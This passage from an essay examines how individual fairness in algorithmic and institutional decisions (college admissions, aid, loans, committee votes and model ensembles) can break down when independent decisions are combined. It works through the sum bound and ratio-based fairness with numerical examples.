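Judging the combined outcome also can't replace judging each decision. Paseau and Saunders note that two unfair distributions sometimes cancel out. Suppose one college gives two applicants who are alike in every relevant respect chances of 0.6 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Each applicant has a 0.68 chance of at least one offer, so the overall outcome is fair. But the applicant with a 0.2 chance at the first college has a legitimate complaint against it, which the second college's opposite prejudice doesn't answer. Dwork and Ilvento show that seemingly unfair components can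 sometimes make up a fair system. That is useful to an engineer who controls every component, but it doesn't excuse a college that makes its decisions independently.

It therefore seems best to apply both tests, making each college answer for its own decisions and some public body answer for the overall outcome. Broome's theory allows for this, because a state that promises a place to every qualified school leaver becomes a distributor, and v then has a claim against it. In Wintein and Heilmann's terms this claim is absolute: the state owes v the place regardless of how it treats anyone else.

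Broome's account of fairness is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly*, a paper on his theory, quotes him as saying that candidates with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if they get nothing. A state that promised everyone a place and then gave nobody one would pass that test, as would Fleisher's college that rejects every applicant. Wintein and Heilmann count the broken promise as unfair in itself, which seems closer to what most people mean by fairness.

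### When earlier decisions were unjust

Every decision so far has been fair, but decision-makers often act on facts that an earlier injustice helped to create. Hellman (2024) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that compounding a prior injustice counts as a reason against an action. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* illustrates this with a life insurer that considers charging a woman more because her partner has abused her. The higher price is accurate, since abuse raises the risk of death, but the woman would be paying more because she was a victim. Better data would not help, because the data are already correct.

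This principle gives a decision-maker some responsibility for what others have done, which seems to be what v needs. But it does not apply to the case of the three fair colleges, because a fair rejection by one college is not an injustice that a rejection by the next could compound.

The principle does apply if v's low score results from injustice, for instance because the authorities underfunded v's school. Each college that relies on the score then harms v again through that injustice. But even a single college would then have reason to discount the score, and the natural way to do so is through the similarity measure, as with the 15 points in the earlier example. Hellman's argument is therefore mainly about what D should be. It can show that the combined gap is worse than it looked, since a smaller D allows a smaller gap, but it does not explain what is wrong with a gap that builds up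 from fair decisions.

*Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* distinguishes several versions of the duty not to compound injustice, and argues that algorithm-assisted decisions rarely conflict with some of them. It also attributes part of the duty's appeal to a separate duty of proportionality. The intuition in the insurance case is strong whichever duty explains it, but it is weaker when the earlier wrong is less directly linked to the new decision, as is usually true with test scores.

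### Principles that carry over from parts to whole

Some principles of justice avoid the problem by design. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) holds that if people start with just holdings and make only just transfers, whatever they end up with is just. Nobody needs to check the overall distribution, because its justice depends only on how it came about. If a million basketball fans each pay a player 25 cents, the player's $250,000 is just, however unequal the result.

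If the colleges own their places and may offer them to whomever they like, as Nozick's principle implies, then a gap of 0.604 is no injustice, but neither is a gap of 1 between two identical applicants at a single college. Accepting the principle therefore means giving up what individual fairness is meant to protect. Nozick does have a point that enforcing a pattern can interfere with free choice. To give u and her twin equal chances of a place, a regulator would have to interfere with the twin's choice to apply to only one college, or else compensate by giving the twin a better chance there.

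Equal division also carries over, since equal shares in every round give equal totals. Rawls's difference principle does not. It allows an inequality only if it benefits the worst off, and among possible arrangements it favours the one in which they do best. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, objects to proposals that apply it to each automated decision separately, because decisions that each follow the principle may not follow it when combined.

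For example, suppose two funds give grants to the same two students, u and v. The first fund can give each student 2 units, or give 1 to u and 6 to v. The second can give each student 2 units, or give 6 to u and 1 to v. Each fund looks only at its own grants and chooses the equal option, because the unequal one would leave a student with 1 unit instead of 2. Each student ends up with 4 units, but would have had 7 if both funds had chosen the unequal option.

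Franke's result supports judging the whole, but the failure here differs from the one at the colleges. Each fund refuses an inequality that the other would have offset, so the funds are too strict. The colleges are too lenient because each allows a gap that the others then add to. A regulator that corrected both problems in the same way, for example by tightening every local rule, would help v but would not improve the two students' grants.

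Rawls meant the difference principle for the basic structure, not for small-scale decisions, so Franke is objecting to how others use it. A reply to Franke, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), agrees that applying the principle locally is not enough and suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may do more for equality. Those policies may well do more for equality of income, but they would not give v a better chance of a college place, so someone still has to be responsible for the outcome of the admissions system.

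### Who could be responsible

An organization can be responsible for correcting a result without being to blame for it. For example, if every factory on a river complies with its permit but the fish still die, the agency that issues the permits has to change them.

The colleges themselves are poorly placed to control the overall gap, because they would have to share information about applicants and agree on whom to favour, which competition law may forbid. In 1991, the US Justice Department sued the eight Ivy League universities and MIT for agreeing on aid offers to students whom more than one of them had admitted.

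A clearing house is in a better position because it produces the overall outcome and can therefore see it. In the United States, for example, medical graduates and hospitals send ranked lists to the National Resident Matching Program, which assigns each graduate to at most one training post. A clearing house also comes close to being the distributor that Broome's theory requires, as if John and Jack had put their money into one fund. But if it only carries out the hospitals' rankings, it will pass on any gap they create. To limit the gap, it would need a similarity measure and the authority to depart from the rankings, and hospitals that disliked the results might leave.

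In online advertising, the platform is already a central body because it decides which advertisement each visitor sees. An employer's job advertisement may fail to reach new mothers because sellers of household goods outbid it for their attention, and the employer may not be allowed to collect the information that would reveal this. The platform is better placed to see the pattern, and Dwork and Ilvento describe a repair that a platform or another third party could carry out without the advertisers' cooperation. But a platform that sells each space to the highest bidder has a motive not to make the repair, since it loses money whenever it allocates a space any other way.

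Where there is neither a clearing house nor a platform, the remaining option is a regulator. It can choose the overall outcome and its measure, collect records from every college, and set limits for each of them, though it doesn't allocate places itself. Setting these limits is difficult. If all three colleges raised v's chance from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall gap would fall to 0.387, so the regulator might lower the limit at each college from 0.4 to 0.3. But the colleges could also comply by cutting u's chance from 0.5 to 0.4, which would leave the overall gap at 0.513, still well above 0.4, and v no better off.

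## Computing the gap when decisions are independent

A regulator who wants to keep the overall gap between u and v within 0.4 has to know how the gaps at separate colleges combine. The calculation is simplest when the decisions are independent, meaning that once we know a person's chances, one college's answer tells us nothing about another's. (Colleges that share information or software don't fit this description.)

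For independent decisions there is a ceiling that holds for every way of combining them. If P_u and P_v are the two people's chances of the overall outcome, and D₁ to D_k are the similarity measures for the k separate decisions, then

|P_u − P_v| ≤ D₁(u,v) + D₂(u,v) + … + D_k(u,v).

This is the sum bound. (Where no source is named for a worked number in what follows, the calculation is the author's own.)

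### Replacing one decision at a time

We can see why the bound holds by starting with u's chances at all three colleges and switching them to v's one college at a time. Each switch lowers the chance of an offer from that college by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Colleges switched to v's chance | Chance of at least one offer | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | |
| One | 0.775 | 0.100 |
| Two | 0.595 | 0.180 |
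| All three | 0.271 | 0.324 |

The falls add up to the overall gap of 0.604. Each is smaller than 0.4 because a college's answer is decisive here only if the other two colleges say no. At the first switch, the other two both still use u's chances, so they both say no with probability 0.25, and the fall is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. At the last switch, they both use v's chances, so they both say no with probability 0.81, and the fall is 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.324.

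Under other rules, a decision is decisive in different circumstances, but the probability that it is decisive is never more than 1. So each switch changes the overall chance by at most the gap at that college, and k switches change it by at most the sum of the k gaps.

The argument relies on independence, because switching one college's chance must leave the other colleges' answers unchanged. It also assumes that the same decision-makers judge both people and that the same rule combines their answers. If the decision-makers or the rule differ, two people whom every decision-maker treats identically can have very different chances of the final outcome. For example, a bank might have two loan officers, one who approves any applicant with probability 0.8 and another who does so with probability 0.2. Each officer is fair, but if the bank sends u to the lenient officer 90 per cent of the time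 and v only 10 per cent of the time, u's chance of a loan is 0.74 and v's is 0.26.

The sum bound is a standard fact of probability theory. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, states it for decisions with any number of possible results. The total variation distance between two people's complete lists of results is at most the sum of the distances for the separate decisions. By the data processing inequality, no rule for turning such a list into an outcome can increase this distance. The sum bound therefore also holds beyond yes/no decisions, for example when colleges also use waiting lists.

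*Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), a paper on a problem from statistical physics, contains another short proof, which resembles the shared random draw that Wu and colleagues studied. If each college draws one number and uses it for both u and v, its answers for the two differ with a probability of only 0.4. The two lists of answers differ only if the answers differ at one or more colleges, which has a probability of at most 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4.

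That sum is 1.2, which is no use to the regulator because no gap can exceed 1. Kontorovich also gives a sharper bound for two decisions, which subtracts the product of the two distances from their sum. For two colleges this gives 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.64, and adding the third in the same way gives 0.784. The bound cannot be lower without knowing the chances themselves, because if v had no chance at any college and u had a chance of 0.4 at each, their overall gap would be exactly 0.784.

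The regulator can also work backwards from a limit on the overall gap to a limit for each college. If each of three colleges keeps its gap to at most 0.156, the overall gap stays below 0.4 under any combining rule and at any level of chances. But in the earlier example with two applicants, a college's expected loss was at least 1 minus the permitted gap, so this limit would raise the minimum loss from 0.6 to 0.844.

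### What always carries over

If two people are at distance 0 for every decision, the sum is 0, so their overall chances are equal however many decisions there are. People who are merely very similar have much weaker protection. Mossé (2023), in *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, describes two people who apply to many universities. One has no chance of admission at any of them, and the other has a tiny chance at each. If that chance is 0.01, the second applicant's chance of at least one place is 0.634 after 100 applications and 0.993 after 500, while the first applicant's is still 0.

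Averaging always preserves fairness, even if the decisions are not independent. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that the mean of k numbers changes by at most 1/k times the total change in those numbers. If k decision-makers each give u and v chances that differ by at most D, the total difference is at most kD, so the averages differ by at most D.

But the average itself has to be used as the person's chance of the outcome. If a college instead averaged three readers' scores for each applicant and admitted everyone above a fixed cut-off of 0.6, two applicants with averages of 0.61 and 0.59 would have chances of admission of 1 and 0.

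Drawing one decision-maker at random has the same effect as averaging, because the chance of a yes is then the average of the separate chances. The draw must use the same probabilities for everyone, which the bank with two loan officers failed to do. Dwork and Ilvento use random draws of this kind in their repair for competing advertisers. College applicants, however, would be worse off. If u and v could each apply to only one of the three colleges, drawn at random, the gap would fall from 0.604 to 0.4, but only because u's chance of a place would fall from 0.875 to 0.5 and v's from 0.271 to 0.1.

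### When one yes is enough

Under the at-least-one rule, a college's decision changes the outcome only if every other college says no. This happens often when the chances of admission are low and rarely when they are high, so the same gap at each college can have very different effects on the overall outcome.

With two identical colleges, an applicant whose chance at each is p gets at least one offer with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The overall gap between u and v is therefore

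(1 − p_v)² − (1 − p_u)² = (p_u − p_v)(2 − p_u − p_v).

If the colleges use the full difference that the rule allows, p_u − p_v equals D, and the overall gap is D(2 − p_u − p_v). This is more than D exactly when p_u + p_v is less than 1. For example, a gap of 0.4 grows to 0.56 when the chances are 0.5 and 0.1, but shrinks to 0.24 when they are 0.9 and 0.5.

The table continues the first of these examples.

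| Number of colleges | v's chance of at least one offer | u's chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.875 | 0.604 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.969 | 0.559 |
| 8 | 0.570 | 0.996 | 0.427 |
| 9 | 0.613 | 0.998 | 0.385 |

The gap is widest at three colleges. After that, u is almost certain of a place and has little left to gain, while v slowly catches up. Dwork and Ilvento plot the same two curves and find that the gap is too large at every number of applications from two to eight.

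Many real applicants fall in this range. Hughes, Correa and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-season report, 2025–2026*, found that first-year applicants who used the Common App, a shared application system, applied to an average of 7.06 member colleges. With seven applications, the gap in the example would be 0.470. Real colleges are not identical and their decisions are not independent, so 0.470 isn't an estimate of the gap in American admissions.

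Because the curves come together as decisions accumulate, Dwork and Ilvento think that tasks with many repeated decisions, such as advertising, are unlikely to suffer from this problem as long as nobody is systematically excluded. Whether that holds depends on how small the chances are. If u has a chance of 0.05 each time and v has 0.01, the permitted gap is 0.04, but the overall gap is 0.234 after seven decisions and 0.540 after 40. It takes more than 300 decisions to bring the gap back within 0.04. A person may well see an advertiser's notices that many times, but would not apply to that many colleges.

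Dwork and Ilvento prove that the at-least-one rule can fail under any non-trivial similarity measure, even if every decision-maker judges everyone. A non-trivial measure puts some pair at a distance D strictly between 0 and 1. A decision-maker can give one member of that pair a chance of 0 and the other a chance of D, and the person-by-person construction described earlier can be used to find fair chances for everyone else. Two copies of this decision-maker produce an overall gap of D(2 − D), which is more than D because D is less than 1. If D is 0.4, the overall gap is 0.64.

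The theorem shows that failure is possible, not that it is common. When colleges treat u and v more alike than they have to, the gap can grow without exceeding D. For example, if D is 0.4 and three colleges each give u a chance of 0.2 and v a chance of 0.1, the overall gap is 0.217, still below D.

### A case that is safe

Dwork and Ilvento also identify a case in which adding a decision-maker cannot cause unfairness. Suppose a set of colleges is fair under the at-least-one rule and gives everyone at least a one-half chance of getting an offer from the set. If a new college is also fair and gives everyone at least a one-half chance, the overall outcome stays fair when it joins.

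Replacing one decision at a time gives a shorter proof than theirs. Let P_u and P_v be the chances of an offer from the existing set, and p_u and p_v the chances at the new college. The new overall gap is the absolute value of

(P_u − P_v)(1 − p_v) + (p_u − p_v)(1 − P_u).

Each difference in chances is at most D, and the multipliers 1 − p_v and 1 − P_u are each at most one half. So the total is at most D/2 + D/2 = D.

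The result requires the existing set to be fair as a whole, a condition that Mossé's restatement omits. Suppose that u has a chance of 0.05 and v a chance of 0.01 at each of 70 colleges. Each college is fair if D is 0.04. The chance of at least one offer is 0.972 for u and 0.505 for v, so both are better than even, but the gap is 0.467. Adding a fair college with chances of 0.54 for u and 0.5 for v reduces the gap only to 0.235, almost six times what D permits.

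Mossé also gives a converse, which says that if the existing set is more likely to reject than accept two people who differ at all, adding two fair colleges can make the overall outcome unfair. This is true if D is small enough, but not always. For example, suppose u and v each have a 0.45 chance of a place from the existing set and D between them is 0.9. Each applicant's overall chance must then be between 0.45 and 1 whichever colleges are added, so the gap cannot exceed 0.55, which is less than D.

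Few selective colleges give every applicant a chance of at least one half, but Dwork and Ilvento point out that the safe case can also apply to groups of colleges. For example, if u has a chance of 0.6 and v has 0.4 at each of four colleges, with D equal to 0.2, no single college meets the condition because v's chance is below one half. Any two of the colleges together give u a chance of 0.84 and v a chance of 0.64, so each pair is fair and gives both applicants a chance above one half. Combining the two pairs is therefore safe, and the gap across all four colleges is only 0.104.

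The proof also works under a weaker condition that is easy to check for one pair of applicants. P_u + p_v only needs to be at least 1, because the two multipliers then add up to at most 1. So a college can safely give v a chance well below one half if the existing set is fair to the pair and gives u a high enough chance.

### Applying to different numbers of colleges

Even two people at distance 0 can have very different chances of a place if they send different numbers of applications, as in the earlier example of u and her twin. If each has a 0.3 chance at every college, the one who applies once has a 0.30 chance of a place, and the one who applies five times has a 0.83 chance.

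Dwork and Ilvento prove that such failures are possible under any non-trivial measure. In their proof, one applicant applies once and the other applies twice, and the extra application widens the existing gap. They suggest that students may apply to more colleges because they can afford the fees, have better advice or have more time to write applications.

Applicants vary widely in how many applications they send. *First-year applications per applicant* (Kim, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) covers 1.2 million people who used the Common App in 2021–22, excluding those who applied only through early decision plans. Fifteen per cent sent one application, the most common number, and 7 per cent sent 15 or more. If each college independently admitted an applicant with probability 0.3, the chance of being admitted somewhere would be 0.30 for those who sent one application and at least 0.995 for those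 who sent 15 or more.

The students who send the most applications are not always rich, so the pattern by income is less simple than Dwork and Ilvento's explanation suggests. Private school students made up 20 per cent of those who applied 15 times or more, compared with 8 per cent of those who applied fewer than five times. But 47 per cent of the first group had received a fee waiver, which Common App often uses as a sign of low income, compared with 22 per cent of the second. Money still matters, because a waiver removes a cost that would otherwise discourage students from applying more widely.

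Students who apply to many colleges also apply to more selective ones. Kim and colleagues found that colleges whose applicants had applied to 12 or more places on average admitted 24 per cent of them, while colleges where the average was below eight admitted 75 per cent. If we treat those rates as an individual's chances, five independent applications at 24 per cent give a 0.746 chance of at least one place, almost the same as one application at 75 per cent. A regulator who counted only applications would see a large inequality between these two applicants, even though they are about equally likely to go to college. The places they get may not be equally good.

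Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, prove that extra applications also help in a market with limited places if the colleges or firms evaluate applicants independently. If they rely on a shared evaluation, extra applications make no difference. They conclude that colleges themselves have a reason to want applicants to send similar numbers of applications, because otherwise a weaker student who applies widely can take a place that a stronger one would have filled.

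### When the number of places is fixed

The tables above hold each applicant's chance at a college constant as the number of colleges grows. In a real market with a fixed number of places, those chances cannot stay constant for long. If there are places for only half the applicants, they cannot all have a chance near 1 of getting a place, so v may never catch up with u.

In Peng and Garg's model, every firm wants the ablest applicants but sees only an estimate of each one's ability, with a random error. Firms make offers to everyone whose estimate is above a cut-off, which settles at the level that fills all the places. In one example, ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and there are places for half the applicants.

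Let D be the difference in ability. In this example each firm is individually fair, because the random error works like the random cut-off described earlier. The next table compares two applicants with abilities of 0.55 and 0.45 as the same total number of places is divided among more firms.

| Number of firms | Chances at each firm | Chances of a place | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.10 |
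| 5 | 0.22 and 0.12 | 0.70 and 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.09 and 0 | 0.90 and 0 | 0.90 |

With 25 firms, each firm's gap is 0.09, within the permitted 0.1, yet the overall gap is ten times as large. Applicants now have 25 chances to receive a lucky estimate, so firms have to raise their cut-off to avoid making too many offers. At the higher cut-off, even the luckiest error cannot get the weaker applicant an offer, but the stronger applicant will get one if any of the 25 estimates is lucky enough.

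Peng and Garg prove in general that, as the number of firms grows, every applicant's chance of a place approaches 0 or 1, depending on which side of a threshold their ability falls. This holds as long as very large errors are rare enough, as they are with the normal distribution. With many firms, each applicant's highest estimate then exceeds their true ability by almost the same amount, so ranking applicants by their highest estimates puts them in order of ability. The market therefore behaves like a fixed cut-off, which individual fairness was supposed to rule out.

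Peng and Garg present this as good news for firms, which together hire nearly the best possible set of people even though each firm judges applicants poorly. If places should go to the most able, an applicant just below the threshold may have no complaint. But the rule that similar people should get similar chances is meant to protect that applicant, who is only slightly less able than someone certain of a place. By this standard, a more accurate system is less fair here, although no firm has done anything to make it so.

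The result is a theorem about a simplified market where all firms want the same people and make independent errors. In Peng and Garg's simulations, which dropped the assumption that applicants' preferences are random, firms that evaluated applicants independently still selected more able people than firms that shared an evaluation. The gap in the example more than doubles with only five firms, so the problem doesn't depend on an unrealistically large market.

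### When every yes is needed

Some outcomes require several approvals. A student may need both admission and financial aid, and a house buyer needs a loan and a willing seller. Under this rule, one decision settles the outcome when all the others are approvals, so high chances of approval widen the gap.

With two identical decision-makers, the overall chances are p_u² and p_v², and the gap is

p_u² − p_v² = (p_u − p_v)(p_u + p_v).

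If the chances p_u and p_v that u and v have at each stage differ by the full distance D, the gap between their overall chances is D(p_u + p_v), which exceeds D exactly when p_u + p_v > 1. In an example from Mossé, u has a chance of 1 and v has a chance of 1/2 at each of two stages. Their overall chances are 1 and 1/4, so the gap grows from 1/2 to 3/4.

A person satisfies the all-required rule unless at least one decision-maker says no. Every result about the at-least-one rule therefore also holds for the all-required rule, with the chance of a no in place of the chance of a yes. The gaps in the table for colleges with chances of 0.5 and 0.1 apply unchanged to successive approvals with chances of 0.9 and 0.5. Someone who needs three approvals has a 0.729 chance of getting them all if each has a chance of 0.9, and a 0.125 chance if each has a chance of 0.5, again a gap of 0.604. Under the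 all-required rule, the safe case covers approval chances of at most one half.

However, low chances make the all-required rule fair in a rather empty sense. Mossé notes that if everyone has at least one decision-maker whose chance of a yes is below D, the overall gap must be below D too, because nobody's overall chance can exceed their lowest separate chance. Suppose three approvals have chances of 0.3 for u and 0.1 for v. Their overall chances are 0.027 and 0.001, so the gap is tiny, but u is 27 times as likely to succeed. (A limit on the ratio of the two chances would treat this case differently.)

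The separate approvals often involve different tasks, with different similarity measures. Dwork and Ilvento prove that the all-required rule can then fail whenever the measure for the overall outcome puts some pair no further apart than either of two separate measures does. The pair must differ under both separate measures and be less than 1 apart for the overall outcome. There are two ways to produce a failure:

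- If one of the separate measures allows a larger gap than the overall measure, that decision-maker uses its full allowance and the other says yes to both people. The larger gap then passes straight through to the overall outcome.
- If all three measures give the same distance, both decision-makers favour the same person. With a distance of 0.4, one could give u and v chances of 0.9 and 0.5, and the other could give them 1 and 0.6. The overall chances are 0.9 and 0.3, a gap of 0.6.

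The larger of the two separate measures isn't always large enough to use for the overall outcome. In Mossé's example with 1 and 1/2, both measures equal 0.5, but the gap is 0.75. The sum of the two measures is always large enough, by the sum bound. But choosing a measure because it makes the system pass gives us no reason to think it reflects how different two people really are.

### Admission with and without aid

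Dwork and Ilvento give an example in which equal treatment at every stage leads to an unequal result. A university admits ten students with the same academic qualifications. Two can pay the full tuition, five need aid for a quarter of it, and three need aid for all of it. The aid office has limited money, so it offers every student a full aid package with the same probability. The two who can pay will attend in any case, and the other eight will attend only if they are offered aid.

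The sum bound does not apply to these ten students because the combining rule is not the same for all of them. Eight need both a place and aid, while two need only a place. Admissions treats all ten alike, and so does the aid office, so the separate gaps sum to zero. But if the chance of aid is 0.425, the gap between a student who can pay and one who cannot is 0.575.

A lottery at that probability costs the university 4.25 full tuitions on average. The same amount would give each student the aid they need, since five quarter tuitions and three full tuitions add up to 4.25. All ten students could then attend, whereas an average of 5.4 attend under the lottery. The aid office's equal treatment therefore wastes money and produces an unfair outcome, and basing aid on need would solve both problems.

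When a student applies to several colleges, she needs both admission and aid from at least one of them, so the two rules apply in turn. The first gives her chance of getting both at each college, and the second gives her chance of getting both from at least one. In the earlier example, Nora's and Tom's chances of an affordable place at one college were 0.3 and 0.5. Across three such colleges, their chances are 0.657 and 0.875, so the gap grows slightly, from 0.2 to 0.218. Across five, it falls to 0.137. If every college turned Nora down for the same reason, such as an error in her financial records, the extra applications would help her much less.

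### Majority votes

When a committee decides by majority, each vote is decisive only if the others are tied, which is most likely when the applicant's chance of a yes from each member is near one half. Majority voting therefore enlarges differences between applicants whose chances are near one half and shrinks differences between those whose chances are near zero or one.

If three members each vote independently for an applicant with probability p, the applicant wins a majority with probability 3p² − 2p³. Chances of 0.5 and 0.6 become 0.5 and 0.648, so a gap of 0.1 grows to 0.148. When two applicants have nearly equal chances, a vote of three widens the gap if those chances are between about 0.21 and 0.79, and narrows it otherwise.

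The next table compares the rules for three identical decisions. In each column, the two applicants start 0.1 apart.

| Rule | Chances 0.1 and 0.2 | Chances 0.45 and 0.55 | Chances 0.8 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one yes | 0.217 | 0.075 | 0.007 |
| Majority | 0.076 | 0.150 | 0.076 |
| All three | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.217 |
| One member drawn at random | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Larger committees widen gaps near the middle of the range further. With 101 members, chances of 0.5 and 0.6 become 0.5 and about 0.98, so the gap grows from 0.1 to about 0.48. Condorcet's jury theorem describes the same pattern for groups voting on a question with a correct answer. *Jury Theorems* explains that if voters are independent and each has the same probability above one half of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as the group grows.

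The same mathematics applies if we replace "right" with "yes". As the committee grows, an applicant whose chance with each member is above one half becomes almost certain to win, and one whose chance is below one half becomes almost certain to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* explains that the majority's probability approaches 1 much faster when each member's is 0.6 than when it is 0.505. Two applicants with chances of 0.51 and 0.49 with each member would need a committee of 9,999 for their chances of winning to reach 0.977 and 0.023, so in ordinary committees this danger comes more from moderate differences than from tiny ones.

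Whether the larger gap is a fault depends on what the votes represent. If a committee is deciding whether a patient has a disease, there is a correct answer, and the members' separate errors only obscure it. A larger committee is then better because it gives different answers for patients whose chances of a yes vote from each member fall on different sides of one half. If the members are judging which of two similar students deserves a scholarship, their uncertainty may reflect how little the students differ. A majority vote of 101 members would turn that slight difference into near certainty for one student and even odds for the other.

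Software often combines several models by voting too. *OxEnsemble* (2025) proves that making each model fair makes the vote fair for some kinds of group fairness, including minimum success rates and limits on differences in error rates. The main condition is that the combined models are more likely to be confidently right than confidently wrong within the relevant parts of the data. The result doesn't limit the gap between two individuals. If every model gave one applicant a chance of 0.5 and a similar applicant a chance of 0.6, a vote among 101 independent models would widen the gap between them from 0.1 to 0.48.

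Individual fairness depends on how the system uses the models' answers. Taking the majority verdict can widen the gap between the applicants' chances. If the system instead averages the models' chances and makes a single random draw, the applicants keep their chances of 0.5 and 0.6, but the system loses the accuracy that voting was meant to provide.

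## Limiting the ratio of two chances instead of their difference

At each of the three colleges in the earlier example, u has a 0.5 chance of admission and v has a 0.1 chance, so u is five times as likely to get in. Their chances of at least one offer are 0.875 and 0.271, so u is only 3.2 times as likely to get one. Combining the decisions increased the difference between the two chances from 0.4 to 0.604 but reduced their ratio.

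The original paper by Dwork and colleagues includes a version of individual fairness that limits the ratio of two chances, and Mossé worked out what happens to this version when independent decisions are combined.

### Why small chances escape the difference version

Two chances cannot differ by more than the larger of them. So if a university gives nobody a chance above 0.02, the difference version does not limit how differently it treats two applicants who are at least 0.02 apart. It could give one a chance of 0.02 and the other no chance because of their surnames. Mossé gives the example of two groups of investors, one of which has invested a cent more than the other. If D between members of the two groups is 0.01, the difference version allows the first group a small chance of a return and the second none.

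One such decision does little damage, because even the favoured person will probably get nothing. The damage builds up when such decisions are repeated, as in Mossé's example of two people who apply to many universities, where one has a tiny chance at each and the other has none.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that the difference version allows one person's chance to be any multiple of another's as long as D between them is above 0. For example, if D is 0.04, a college can give u a 0.04 chance of getting in and v a 0.0004 chance, which makes u a hundred times as likely to get in.

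Group fairness has the same problem. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, imagine a program that wrongly labels 2 per cent of black defendants and 1 per cent of white defendants as likely to reoffend. The difference is one percentage point, but black defendants are twice as likely to be mislabelled. They asked five teams why their papers had measured differences, and all five had simply followed earlier work. They recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences.

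### The ratio version

A decision-maker satisfies the ratio version if, for every pair u and v,

p_u ≤ exp(D(u,v)) × p_v,

and the same holds with u and v exchanged. Here exp(D) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power D. A distance of 0 requires equal chances, a distance of 0.1 lets one chance be about 11 per cent larger than the other, and a distance of 0.693 lets it be twice as large.

This version needs a different scale for the similarity measure D, which can be any number from 0 upwards. If D could not exceed 1, the strongest applicant's chance could be at most 2.7 times the weakest's, which few selective colleges would accept.

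For the same D, the ratio version is stricter than the difference version. If p_u is the larger chance, p_v must be at least exp(−D) times p_u, so the gap is at most p_u(1 − exp(−D)), which is never more than D. If D is 0.4 and a college gives u a chance of 0.5, the ratio version requires it to give v at least 0.335, while the difference version requires only 0.1.

### Combining independent decisions

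Mossé proves one result for each of the two main combining rules, assuming that the decisions are independent.

Under the all-required rule, the distances add up. A person's overall chance is the product of the separate chances, so the ratio between two people's overall chances is the product of the separate ratios. Each separate ratio is at most exp(Dᵢ), so the overall ratio is at most exp(D₁ + D₂ + … + D_k). For example, if u is twice as likely as v to be admitted and twice as likely to get aid, u is four times as likely to get both.

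Under the at-least-one rule, the largest single distance is enough to limit the ratio. Mossé proves this with algebra for two decision-makers and then extends it to any number, but it can also be proved with coin tosses. Suppose u is at most twice as likely as v to get an offer at each college.

1. Toss a fair coin for each offer that u receives, and cancel the offer if the coin lands tails.
2. An offer from any given college now reaches u and survives with half of u's original chance, which is no more than v's chance there.
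3. Since the decisions are independent, the chance that u keeps any offer is therefore no more than v's chance of getting one.
4. But if u received any offers, at least one survives with a probability of one half or more, because the first offer alone survives half the time.
5. So v's chance of at least one offer is at least half of u's.

For a limit other than 2, keep each offer with a probability of 1 divided by that limit.

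Mossé also shows that both results are tight, meaning that no smaller distance would work for every set of decision-makers. Under the all-required rule, the overall ratio reaches the limit whenever every decision-maker favours the same person as much as it is allowed to. Under the at-least-one rule, the overall ratio comes close to the limit when one college matters far more than the rest. For example, if one college gives u and v chances of 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.0011 and 0.001, the overall ratio is 1.995.

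Many systems stay well below the limit. The next table shows two people whose chances with each decision-maker are 0.04 and 0.02.

| Number of decision-makers | Chances of at least one yes | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 and 0.020 | 0.020 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.185 and 0.096 | 0.089 | 1.92 |
| 20 | 0.558 and 0.332 | 0.226 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 0.983 and 0.867 | 0.116 | 1.13 |

With 20 decision-makers, the difference is about eleven times what it was with one, while the ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.68. A regulator who limited the ratio to 2 would find every row fair, but one who limited the difference to 0.02 would find only the first row fair.

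The result for the all-required rule is less useful to the regulator. In the earlier example of three approvals, u was three times as likely as v to pass each stage and 27 times as likely to pass them all. If the regulator allows a ratio of at most 3, both at each stage and overall, every stage complies but the system as a whole fails. This happens however high or low the chances are, whereas limiting the difference is safe when the chances are low enough. To keep the overall ratio within 2 across ten stages, the regulator would have to limit the ratio at each stage to about 1.07.

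### Acceptances and refusals

If two people's chances of a yes differ by 0.1, so do their chances of a no, but the ratio between their chances of a yes can be very different from the ratio between their chances of a no. Suppose that with each of five decision-makers, u has a 0.95 chance of a yes and v has a 0.90 chance. These chances are nearly equal, but v is twice as likely as u to get a no from each decision-maker and 32 times as likely to get a no from all five.

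In this case the 32-fold difference hardly matters, since even v fails everywhere only once in 100,000 times. But if the chances are 0.75 for u and 0.5 for v, the ratio is the same, and v fails everywhere about 3 per cent of the time, compared with only 0.1 per cent for u.

The version in the original paper by Dwork and colleagues limits the ratio for every outcome, including refusals. However, v gets no place only if every college refuses, so the all-required rule applies to refusals and their distances add up. Mossé therefore treats acceptances and refusals separately. The result that the largest single distance is enough covers only a person's chance of being accepted somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento note that in some settings a person would rather not be selected, and that in others we may want fairness in both respects.

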